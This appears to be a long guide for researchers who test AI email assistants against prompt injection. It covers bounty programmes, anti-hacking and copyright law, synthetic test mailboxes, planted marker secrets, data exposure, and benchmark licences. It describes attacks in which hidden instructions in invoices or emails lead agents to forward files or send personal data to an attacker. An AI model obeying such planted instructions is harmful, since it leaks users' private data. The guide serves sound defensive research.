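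OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, such as prompts that make the model rude or return information anyone could find with a search engine. For some serious kinds of harm, it runs private campaigns instead. OpenAI accepts applications to its programme on biological risks continuously and has announced a date after which only GPT-5.6 is in scope. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the 2025 round covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (OpenAI, 2025). An academic who joins on those terms can test the model but may not be free to publish the results.

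Other companies treat jailbreaks differently. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $25,000 in 2025 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden topics.

OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, but only for the older Security Bug Bounty. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical flaw in a core product now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional findings earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI can move reports between the Security and Safety programmes, so a prompt injection report might end up in the better-paid one. Typical rewards were far lower in the spring. DIGIT found that the Security programme had paid an average of $590.95 over three months, and that the first two rewards in the Safety programme averaged $500.

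### One company's consent does not cover connected services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect assistants to outside tools such as calendars and file stores. OpenAI requires anyone testing risks from MCP to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. Similarly, under HackerOne's statement, the company cannot authorise research on third-party AI systems, and its promises do not bind the owners of those systems.

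A company can waive only its own rights. It can let researchers into its computers and drop its contract claims, but it cannot authorize access to a mail host's computers or waive the host's claims. The host's staff may see only an account sending suspicious messages.

Suppose the assistant the invented team wants to test reads mail at one company, saves attachments with another and gets its model from a third. The assistant's maker has agreed to the test, but the other three companies have not. The team can disconnect the file storage, since the study doesn't need it, and may be able to connect the assistant to a mailbox on the team's own server. If the product accepts only certain mail hosts, the team reads the host's terms and, if necessary, writes to the host for permission.

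The model supplier is harder to deal with because the team may not know who it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers forward relevant reports to their suppliers or disclose which AI services they use. Until more of them do, the team can ask the assistant's maker to name its supplier and confirm in writing that the supplier's terms allow the test.

### What the law adds

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. A researcher who types hostile prompts into her own account is using a part that the company opened to her, so prosecution looks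 less likely than it did before the ruling. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. And if a hijacked assistant fetched another customer's file, the researcher would plainly have reached something off limits to her.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would avoid charging people for good-faith security research under the same Act, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) recounts. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own computer-crime statutes, and companies can still bring civil claims. The policy's definition of security research also fits some AI studies badly. A prompt injection that leaks a file clearly exposes a security flaw, but getting a model to write abusive text may not. Longpre and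 colleagues had to widen the definition to apply it to safety research.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Office refused to add one for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. That reasoning was fair, though it did little to help researchers whose accounts had been suspended.

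The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round in June 2026 and published its proposed rules in October. A team that plans to get past a technical lock, rather than only send text to an assistant, should read them with a lawyer. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) covers section 1201, ordinary copyright, contract law and the anti-hacking statute.

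Some countries protect researchers by law. Belgium has allowed good-faith testing without the owner's permission since 2023, provided that researchers do only what is necessary, promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and do not publish without the centre's agreement. The last condition could delay an academic paper. Britain's Computer Misuse Act contains no comparable defence, but the government committed in late 2025 to revising it, according to *Above the Parapets*, a blog post from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers.

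### What researchers fear most

The best evidence on how these laws affect people comes from Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the United States or Britain, who discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who support such researchers.

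The interviewees named contract law more often than any other legal risk, ahead of both countries' anti-hacking statutes. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) attributes this to terms of service, which essential research often risks breaking. A threat of legal action can disrupt a project and cost a great deal even if its legal basis is weak and the company never follows through. The Justice Department's policy does not help here because it does not affect private claims.

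Some researchers abandoned projects or withdrew talks. Others found flaws but kept them secret because they feared the consequences, which leaves users exposed and makes the researcher a target. Three interviewees described being offered "life-changing money" for flaws they hadn't reported and for their silence.

The interviewees also listed fraud, which researchers can be accused of if they hide their identity or give false information to gain access to a system. The invented team's mailbox needs made-up people, but the researchers do not need to deceive the provider about who opened the account. If the terms require real details, a researcher can register in their own name and use the invented names only in the messages.

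University lawyers helped some interviewees and undermined others. One interviewee warned that institutional lawyers "are there to protect the university", while researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it. Telling the university early is still sensible, because it is more likely to support a project it already knows about. However, the university's lawyer does not represent the doctoral student whose name is on the account.

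Park and Thomas looked for people who had experienced legal risk, so their interviews cannot establish how often it arises. Pisaniello and colleagues nevertheless call such risks "commonplace", which is plausible for breaches of contract because so many terms restrict testing. The interviews are much better evidence of how legal threats affect the researchers who receive them.

### Should every provider offer a safe harbour?

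Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should not have to negotiate each test. They proposed that major AI developers commit to a legal safe harbour, under which they would not take legal action against good-faith research that follows their disclosure policies, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

They report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers might choose milder topics to avoid trouble. Special-access programmes for researchers seemed to favour people with contacts inside the company. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who want the change, so it does not show how common the problems were. Later interviews by Park and Thomas support the central claim, at least for security research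 in general.

Providers have reasons to limit testing. Their terms deter misuse, as Longpre and colleagues accept. Providers cannot easily tell a researcher's attempt to hijack an assistant from a criminal's, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Companies also doubt that some reports are useful. Piao and colleagues found eight companies that excluded AI flaws because nobody had demonstrated enough impact, seven that regarded the behaviour as expected, and five that objected that it was not reproducible. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

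Most of these are good reasons not to pay for a report, but they do not justify threatening the person who wrote it. Telling researchers from attackers is also much less of a problem for a legal safe harbour. The company can decide whether that promise applies after the event, when it can see whether the person avoided harm and reported the flaw, so the promise does not protect a thief who did neither.

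Protecting accounts is harder because the company has to decide whether to suspend one while the suspicious traffic is still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching lets the work continue, but it would probably favour people at well-known institutions, and criminals would have good reason to steal a protected account. Anybody can appeal, but the experiment stops in the meantime. A quick appeal seems easier to ask of every provider, and vouching could be used for studies that cannot be interrupted.

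HackerOne's statement now supplies much of the proposed legal protection where a company adopts it. It does not supply the technical protection.

### Going ahead against the terms

A team may get no answer from the company, or find that the terms forbid what the study needs. USENIX may still accept the paper if the authors weighed the risks first and can justify going ahead. According to *Above the Parapets*, Park and Thomas recommend that conferences explicitly separate law from ethics and stop enforcing any country's law.

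There is a good argument for that separation. A company can write terms that forbid embarrassing research as well as harmful research, and a conference that enforced every such clause would let companies decide what the public learns about their products. But the team accepted the terms, which may also protect other people, such as customers who share the servers. The team therefore needs a reason to break the particular clause beyond the general value of security research.

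Suppose the email company has not replied after four weeks, and its terms forbid any attempt to bypass safeguards. Running all 3,000 tests on its product would be hard to defend, because tests on the team's own assistant can answer most of the question. Sending ten messages by hand between the team's mailboxes would be easier to defend, because they would test the company's filters, which the team's own assistant lacks. The likely consequences are some lost time for an engineer and the loss of the account. The team could reasonably send them if the account belongs to the senior researcher and not to the student whose thesis depends on it, and if the university knows about the plan.

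If the company had refused in writing, the team would need a stronger justification, such as evidence that users are already at risk and that the company has ignored earlier reports. Without one, the team should drop the product test and limit the paper's claims to its own assistant. In either case, the team should write down its reasoning before it sends the first message, while it can still change the plan.

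## Building test data without private records

A company's permission to test its assistant does not cover the people whose mail the assistant reads. The invented team needs a few hundred realistic work messages. The quickest way to get them is to copy a real person's mail, but copies would then end up with model providers and in the logs of 3,000 runs.

### Which records are private

A record is private if the people in it would expect it to be, regardless of who holds it or how easy it is to obtain. Researchers can easily use their own mail, but they cannot consent for the people who wrote to them, and neither can a volunteer who offers a mailbox. An employer may have the right to read its customer logs to run its service, but customers who wrote to get a refund would not expect their messages to be used for research, even by an engineer who already has access to them. Anyone can download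 leaked mail or scraped chats, but the people in them never agreed to that, and each new use spreads the leak further.

Public collections of chatbot conversations are harder to judge, because the users may have agreed to share them. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built one, WildChat, by offering free chatbots to people who accepted a data-sharing agreement. *WildChat* (2024) reports that the public version held 1,039,785 conversations and that the researchers anonymised personal details before releasing it.

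Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, tested how well that had worked by running a second detector over 5,000 of the English conversations. More than 70% of the queries still contained something the detector classed as personal information. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that such detectors are not built to find.

The 70% probably overstates the exposure, since many of the names came from stories and may be fictional. The detector also made mistakes, and none of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were correct. But most of them were access tokens for online services, which can be just as damaging to publish. One string it labelled as a passport number was a real one. Users had also pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, so the collection includes people who never used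 the chatbot or agreed to be included.

Mireshghallah and colleagues altered the names in their published examples and notified WildChat's maintainers before publication. The maintainers then took steps to remove the reported data, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but they could not remove it from copies that others had already downloaded.

WildChat also labels each conversation with a hashed internet address, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) combined these codes with browser details to group conversations by user. SWE-Chat, a newer collection of about 6,000 conversations with coding agents, links each conversation to a GitHub username or code repository name, although its creators removed the personal details they detected.

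The invented team's mailbox should not contain such conversations, even if their licence allows it. Users who agreed to share a chat for research may not have expected to become the victim in an attack experiment, and the people they wrote about had no say.

### Why removing names is not enough

In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication and gave them to a model that could search the web. The model linked six to specific works, some of which had a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

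In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). They could not tell how many they had missed, so they also wrote 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew. When they masked the names and other named entities in 143 of these, at least one of 12 model configurations still identified the person in 85.3% of them. They had drawn the 143 from interviews that some model could already identify, so the rate for all 822 would be lower. But the result shows that masking does little once a text is identifiable, since a job, a project and a span of years can single out one person without any name.

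Email is full of combinations of details that can identify a person without a name. If a research team deleted the name of a woman who wrote to a colleague about her illness, her neighbours could still recognise her from her job title and the dates of her treatment.

### Building the mailbox

The team should start from the situation it wants to test rather than disguise a real message. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Hearsay*, a study of whether an outsider can check the record that an AI agent's software keeps of its work. Eight of their 14 tasks came from failures in production systems. For each, they wrote a small new code repository with synthetic data that reproduced only the mechanism of the failure, such as a "dry run" option that still changes files. No employer's code or data went into the benchmark.

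Dai and colleagues also checked that every task worked. A test had to fail on the original code, pass after the correct fix, fail again when they removed the fix, and behave identically without a network connection. A team testing an email assistant can run a similar check. If, in a real incident, an assistant forwarded a contract because of a hidden line in an invoice, the team can write a new invoice and contract, then confirm that the assistant can complete the user's request when the hidden line is absent.

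The next step is a fact sheet for the invented people. If the mailbox belongs to the purchasing manager of a small tile importer, the sheet lists her colleagues, suppliers and family, with their jobs, writing habits and important dates. Every message has to agree with the sheet. Otherwise a wrong answer may come from the data and not from the attack. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, had to exclude a banking task because the scoring program checked for a balance of $12,450 while the page displayed $8,432.67. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial agents retain about their users, gives another reason to invent the facts. If researchers know where every detail came from, they can distinguish a leak from information the model already had. Two experts checked that study's samples by hand and corrected them where necessary.

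Some invented details can belong to a real person by accident. For several kinds there is a choice that avoids this.

| Detail | Safer choice |
|---|---|
| Email and web addresses | A domain ending in .test, or example.com, which internet standards reserve |
| American phone number | A number from 555-0100 to 555-0199, a range kept for fiction |
| Payment card | A test number published by a payment company |
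| Street address | An invented street in an invented town |
| Password or access key | A random string that has never opened a real account |

Saban's benchmark follows these precautions closely. It tests web-browsing agents on eight websites that Saban wrote and hosted. The web addresses that reveal a successful attack all end in .test, and no task contains real personal data, account numbers or credentials. None of the 140 valid multi-step attack runs on two recent models succeeded.

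Saban also replicated another group's benchmark using that group's own pages, and some agents went to real Google addresses, where a login page stopped them. The invented team's 120 borrowed cases could have the same problem, so the team should search them for live addresses before the first run.

### Planting secrets and counting leaks

To measure leakage, the team plants marker secrets, invented strings that should never leave the mailbox. The kind of secret matters because a model may protect one kind and leak another. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make a fictitious banking agent email a customer's data to an attacker while it worked on 16 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents. Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across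 six models. Five of the six, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never revealed the password when the attacker asked only for that. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases when the request left the password out, so a test mailbox whose only secret was a password would have made it look safe.

Alizadeh and colleagues then asked four language models to list the information and services that a bank handles, and used the merged lists to write 32 more tasks. The larger set covers more than 30 kinds of invented personal data, and attacks on it succeeded about 15% of the time. The attacker's address in these tests is at gmail.com, a live mail service. The address was probably harmless because the banking tools were fictional, but a team that reused the cases with a working "send" function could email a file to a stranger.

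Their pseudocode counts a value as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or logs. With an ordinary value such as an account balance, this could count a correct answer as a leak, because one of the tasks is to report the balance. The email team should count a leak only when a marker appears in something addressed to the attacker.

The study should also generate new markers for every run. At three per run, it needs 9,000 markers. If each is a random ten-character reference drawn from 32 symbols, there are about 10^15 possibilities, and the chance that any two markers coincide is below one in 20 million. If a marker from run 12 then turns up in run 22, the clean-up between runs failed. The markers can be presented as booking references or licence keys, because real ones are also long and random, whereas a label such as "SECRET-1" might reveal to the model that it is in a test.

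An agent may change a marker before sending it, so the scoring program should ignore spaces, hyphens and capitalization, and check common encodings. Partial matches need a separate category. In one of Saban's runs, the model copied the format of an employee number but left the digits as placeholders, so it partly followed the attacker's instructions but leaked nothing.

The count of attempted leaks should come from the stand-in "send" function and the connection to the model, not only from the agent's own transcript. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a programming agent, left some of the model's requested actions out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. The software had refused those actions and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals. If an email agent did the same, its transcript would omit any attempted leak that the software refused.

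The rest of the mailbox is filler. Of 300 messages, 120 could be newsletters, receipts and automatic notices, 150 could belong to conversations, and 30 could be oddities such as an empty reply or a message sent to the wrong person. Some of the innocent messages should contain instructions, such as a request to forward an invoice to the accounts department. Otherwise the attack is the only message with instructions, and a defence that blocks all instructions will seem better than it is.

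A language model can write most of the test data, provided that the team does not give it real mail to imitate. Even then, it may describe a real person, because models retain facts about individuals. Three of the open-weight models that Wen and Li tested identified 15–28% of their interview subjects without searching the web. The team should search for each invented name together with the job, employer and town, and change the details if they fit somebody. A common name alone will always match someone and does little harm. Wen and Li decided not to release their interviews because they had based them on real people, although every answer was synthetic.

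### Does invented mail predict leaks of real mail?

Real mailboxes contain private jokes, broken formatting and unfinished business. In tidy invented mail, an assistant might notice a hidden instruction more easily, or it might follow the instruction more readily because there is less to distract it. In either case, the measured leak rate would be a poor guide to the risk for real users.

Good synthetic text can at least look real. Wen and Li showed 30 people a mixture of 50 real and 50 synthetic interviews and collected three judgements on each interview. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing, and called about 70% of each kind real.

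Although people could not tell the synthetic interviews from real ones, the best models identified about 48% of the synthetic subjects, against the 3.4% verified among the real interviews. Much of the gap must come from the design, since Wen and Li chose synthetic subjects with public web pages and knew every correct answer, while for the real interviews they could count only the matches they could verify. Still, anyone who took 48% as the risk to the real participants would have been badly misled.

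The banking study shows that the choice of synthetic data can also change which defence looks best. One defence repeats the user's request after every action. With GPT-4o, it stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks but let 7.3% through on the extended set, where two other defences did much better. Both sets were synthetic, so the result is evidence that the variety of test data matters, but it doesn't show whether realism does.

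A direct test would run the same attacks on real and invented mailboxes. Neither Alizadeh and colleagues nor Saban did this, so the objection still holds for leak rates. It is much weaker against the finding that a model can leak at all, because forwarding even an invented contract shows that the model will obey a stranger's instruction. A team using invented data can also measure how much its results depend on the mailbox's contents, for instance by running 50 cases in a sparse, a normal and a crowded version. If the success rate changes a lot, the paper should report the range instead of a single figure.

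### When a study needs real records

Sometimes the data's owner can do work that outsiders should not. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be released, then repeated the analysis on WildChat so others could check it. The invented team could ask an email company for totals, such as the usual length of a conversation or the share of automatic messages, and match its clutter to them. The company could also run the attacks internally, on the mailboxes of staff who agree, and return only the counts. The people who correspond with those staff would still not have consented, but no outsider would read their messages.

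Volunteers can also donate mail. Donations are simplest when everyone in a conversation agrees, and researchers should ask separately for permission to run attacks on the messages, send them to a model provider and publish them. Even with full consent, a team can end up with data that it should not release. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants had agreed to let the researchers share their conversations once anonymised. The researchers could easily replace addresses but found it very hard to remove details such as a dated career history.

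Consent to release a transcript may not include consent to be identified, as Anthropic's interviews show. The company told Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general-workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing participants said would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

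Controlled access is a compromise between publishing records and withholding them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found that a model could still infer users' country and gender fairly well from logs stripped of names and users' explicit statements about themselves. It recommends secure environments for approved researchers and binding agreements that forbid re-identification. These measures suit a donated mailbox better than a public download does, though they depend on people honoring the agreements.

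A team that wants to use real records should go to its ethics board before anyone opens them, because reading them is already an intrusion. There may be little to review if the mailbox is entirely invented. Dai and colleagues judged their study to be minimal-risk and did not submit it to a board, partly because the tasks contained no real person's data. Many universities want to decide for themselves whether a study needs review, so it is safer to ask for that decision in writing.

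### Model providers, logs and screenshots

Sending a record to a provider's model discloses it to the provider, even if no employee reads it. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. The copies exposed nobody because the data was synthetic. If they had used donated mail, the provider would also have had copies of it.

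Consumer chatbots can pass users' text to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and Chaton, sent conversation text in readable form to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Pasting a real email into a chatbot to have the names removed therefore risks disclosing those names. A study that has to process real mail can avoid this by running an open-weight model on the team's own machine.

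Logs and screenshots need cleaning even when the whole mailbox is invented. They can contain the researchers' names, provider keys, account numbers and the titles of other browser tabs. The team can first search for strings it knows, such as its own keys and usernames, and then run a local detector for patterns such as phone numbers. A person should then read what will be published, since the detector used on WildChat often missed details in unusual formats. In a screenshot, covering details with a solid block is safer than blurring them, and the team should export a flat image so that nobody can remove the block.

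### When a test exposes a real person

If the assistant returns an attachment from another customer's mailbox during the ten messages on the commercial product, the researcher should stop at once and not repeat the request to see whether it happens again. The report to the company should include the time, the account, the request and a description of what appeared. It does not need a full copy of the attachment, since one screenshot with the contents covered is usually enough.

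One named person should keep that material in an encrypted folder, outside the shared project drive and the team's chat. The team then tells whoever can end the exposure, in this case the company. If a borrowed test case contains a real phone number, the team tells the benchmark's maintainers. It should also inform the university's data-protection office the same day. Under European law, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and the office must determine whether that duty applies.

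Li contacted Anthropic within a day of the interviews' release and attached only a few re-identified examples so the company could verify the finding. Li also suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic clarified the description of the data set but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. Li published the general method without the identities, the detailed prompts or the techniques for getting around safeguards. Wen and Li later also withheld their matches, partly because a wrong match could implicate someone who had never been interviewed.

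Once the company confirms that it has what it needs, the team deletes its copies, including those in backups and in the provider's stored conversations where it can. If the company or the university asks the team to preserve evidence, the team keeps the restricted copy until whoever asked agrees to its deletion. The team's own note should record what kind of data appeared, who saw it, whom the team told and when it deleted the copies, but not the data itself.

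## Checking the licences of benchmark data

A test case that contains no private records can still belong to somebody. The invented team downloaded its 120 borrowed cases from a page that names a licence, but that licence may not cover everything in the files. It may also allow the team to run the cases but not to publish them.

### Why one benchmark can carry several licences

A prompt injection benchmark usually has three parts. The first is the code that loads the cases and scores the answers. The second is the material the benchmark's makers wrote, such as the hidden instructions. The third is the texts in which they hid those instructions, often emails, news stories or tables written by other people. Each part can have a different copyright owner, and each owner can set different licence terms or none.

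A licence is permission from a copyright owner, so a benchmark's makers can license only what they own or have authority to license. If they put a newspaper's article in a folder marked "MIT" (a permissive software licence), the newspaper has not agreed to that licence. A team that copies the article may infringe the newspaper's copyright even if it believed the label.

NewsQA, a set of more than 100,000 questions about CNN stories, shows how a licence label for one part of a data set can spread to another. Microsoft Research offers only the questions and answers on its *NewsQA Dataset* page. It says there that it does not own the stories and that CNN waives no rights in them, and it directs users elsewhere to get them. But Hugging Face's page for NewsQA tags the whole data set as MIT. The licence text further down that page is headed "NewsQA Code" and grants rights in "the Software". The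 page also includes a CNN story as a sample record. Someone searching the platform for MIT-licensed data could easily conclude that the stories were free to copy.

Some newer benchmarks keep their own licence separate from those of their sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a security benchmark about harmful add-ons for AI agents, draws on 13 sources and leaves each under its own terms. Its policy does not treat a public repository as permission to redistribute, or let a permissive licence on the whole benchmark override a stricter one on a source. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) takes its problems from 836 research papers, and each problem carries the licence of the paper it came from. The invented team also needs to record the licence for each case, because two cases in the same folder may have different owners.

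Tools also have licence terms. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 127 tasks for agents that use outside tools, lists licences for its starting environments, tool servers and coding agents. If a language model drafted some of the invented team's own 80 cases, the team should also check what the provider's terms allow it to do with the output.

### Four permissions to look for

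The team first needs permission to run the cases, which involves copying them to its own machine and, for a commercial model, sending them to the provider. Most owners who publish a benchmark intend people to run it. However, if a research agreement requires the data to stay inside one institution, the team cannot send it to an outside provider and may have to run those cases only on an open-weight model in its laboratory.

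Permission to alter the cases matters more here than in most research, because the team has to change the emails it borrows. It hides instructions in them and replaces names and dates so that they fit the mailbox of its invented purchasing manager.

Publishing results usually raises the fewest licensing problems. Copyright does not generally protect facts, such as the share of hidden instructions that a model obeyed, though a contract can restrict their publication. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) therefore releases scores and descriptive data but no questions, reference answers, prompts or model-generated text. Each file of scores is still subject to its source's terms. An excerpt printed in a paper is a partial copy, so it needs permission or a copyright exception, such as the one many countries have for quotation.

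The last permission covers passing on copies, which a team can do without meaning to. Every full log of a run contains the test message, and the model's answer may repeat it. If the team in the invented study posted its logs, it would publish each borrowed case 15 times, even if it had left the cases out of its data folder.

### What the common terms demand

The table shows the rules on sharing under each kind of term. The six standard licences usually allow anyone to run the material privately, but only for non-commercial purposes if the licence has that limit.

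| Terms | Share exact copies | Share altered copies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files |
| Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) | Yes | Yes | Credit the creator, link to the licence, state any changes |
| CC BY with share-alike (SA) | Yes | Yes | As CC BY, and put altered versions under the same or a compatible licence |
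| CC BY with non-commercial (NC) | Yes | Yes | As CC BY, for non-commercial purposes only |
| CC BY with no-derivatives (ND) | Yes | No | As CC BY |
| Custom research agreement | Only if it says so | Only if it says so | Whatever the parties agreed |
| Access on request | Depends on the terms behind the gate | Depends on the terms behind the gate | Each user applies to the owner |
| No licence | No | No | Ask the owner, or rely on an exception |

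The MIT licence requires that its notice be included in "all copies or substantial portions" of the work. Apache 2.0 has slightly more requirements, including reproducing the contents of any file named NOTICE. Both licences were written for software, but people also apply them to conversations. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, in which people chose between pairs of model answers, is labelled MIT, and OpenAssistant's oasst1, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, is labelled Apache 2.0.

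Creative Commons wrote its licences for text, images and other creative work. Some of them add conditions to CC BY, and these can be combined, as in CC BY-NC-SA. *WirelessMathBench-XL* uses plain CC BY for the audit data its makers produced themselves.

The non-commercial condition in the current version of the licence excludes uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", so it depends on the use rather than on who the user is. Using the data for a university doctoral thesis about email assistants should count as non-commercial, but running the same cases on a product before launch probably would not if a sponsor paid the university to do it.

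No-derivatives terms limit what prompt injection researchers can release. The current version of these terms lets people change a work for themselves but not share the result. A finished test case is someone else's text with an instruction added, so researchers could build and run it but not release it. Such terms are rare. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the licences of 90,469 data sets on Hugging Face and found 1,175 with a no-derivatives condition, about 1.3%.

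SUSHI3, a data set about people's preferences in sushi, is unrelated to security but has a custom agreement with unusually clear wording. Its terms permit research use and then state, "You must not redistribute." *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses SUSHI3 in a benchmark and complies by having users download the data from its creator's archive.

Gated data, which is available only on request, can come with permissive or strict terms. The gate controls who gets the data, so a researcher who is granted access should not share copies with people who have not applied, unless the terms clearly allow it. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, does not redistribute tasks whose source is gated, has no clear public licence or has ambiguous terms. For these tasks, it releases only identifiers and pass-or-fail results, where permitted.

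If a data set has no licence, its owner keeps all rights under copyright. *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for handling tables, lists the terms of one source, Pylon, as "Unspecified" because its repository has no licence file. A hosting platform's terms may still permit limited use. According to *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Hugging Face's terms of service cover use of an unlicensed data set through the platform. Those terms would not obviously let a team copy the data set to its own website.

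### BIPIA, task by task

Microsoft's *BIPIA* is a prompt injection benchmark with five tasks. Its repository stores the attack instructions separately from the context data, the outside texts in which they will be hidden, and a program combines the two. Anyone reusing a finished case therefore has to check the licences of at least two texts.

| Task | Source of the outside text | Terms at the source | In the repository? |
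|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | OpenAI Evals | MIT | Yes |
| Questions about tables | WikiTableQuestions | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes |
| Questions about code | Stack Exchange | CC BY-SA, in a version that depends on the date of the post | Yes |
| Questions about web pages | NewsQA, built on CNN stories | CNN keeps its rights in the stories | No |
| Summarisation | XSum, built on BBC articles | Conflicting labels | No |

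The emails come from Evals, OpenAI's collection of tests for language models, which accepts contributions from outsiders. Contributors agree to put their data under the MIT licence and must have "adequate rights" to upload it. The licence on an email is therefore valid only if its contributor had those rights. If a contributor had pasted in a stranger's message, OpenAI could not have licensed it to Microsoft, and Microsoft could not license it to anybody else. To be certain about an email, a team would have to find the original contribution and check where its text came from.

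The tables need more care at release. Hugging Face lists WikiTableQuestions under CC BY-SA 4.0. A table with a hidden instruction added is probably an adaptation of the original. If so, anyone who publishes it has to credit the source, state the change and keep the share-alike terms, so a team could not put it in an MIT-licensed folder with its own work. The same rules apply to the Stack Exchange material. Share-alike does not extend to unrelated files in the same archive, so the team's own cases could keep their own licence.

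For web questions and summarisation, Microsoft provides no context data "due to license issues". Users have to read the terms at the source, download the texts there and process them with Microsoft's scripts. This was prudent in the case of XSum, whose licence is unclear. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "xsum"* lists the licence as "unknown" and has an empty licensing section, although the data set contains more than 226,000 BBC articles. A second Hugging Face page labels XSum CC BY-SA 4.0. Neither page shows that the BBC agreed to have its articles distributed or licensed in this way. If it did not, the CC BY-SA licence can cover at most what XSum's makers added.

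Microsoft leaves these texts out, so it doesn't pass on copies of them. But each user who follows the instructions makes a new copy, even if they use a script to download the texts. They have to decide whether that copy is allowed by CNN's or the BBC's terms, or by a copyright exception.

Microsoft also asks people to use the code only for research on indirect prompt injection. It writes in the same README file, the introduction to the repository, that the file is "not intended to supersede the applicable license terms", so the restriction seems to be only a request unless the licence repeats it. A team doing that kind of research loses nothing by honouring it. Microsoft also offers to consider takedown requests from owners who think the repository infringes their rights, which is a sensible precaution when the material comes from so many sources.

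### How far to trust a label

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* lists several more licence conflicts like XSum's among its sources. One repository's README gives the licence as MIT, but there is no licence file and no named copyright holder. A repository containing a file of leaderboard scores is under Apache 2.0, but a badge there puts the data under CC BY-NC 4.0. A page from LMSYS, a research group known for comparing chatbots, says "license: other" and gives no terms. When labels disagree, it is safest to follow the stricter one until the owner replies.

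Two audits measured related problems on a much larger scale. In the newer, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each linking a Hugging Face data set, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that used the model. In 28,724 of the chains, all three were labelled with permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The researchers checked whether each data set, model and application in those chains included the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

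| Item with a permissive label | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The widely quoted figure that 96.5% of data sets lack the licence text is a share of these 1,015, not of all 3,338 in the traced chains. The data sets without the text include hh-rlhf. The other conversation collection, oasst1, has the text but names no copyright holder.

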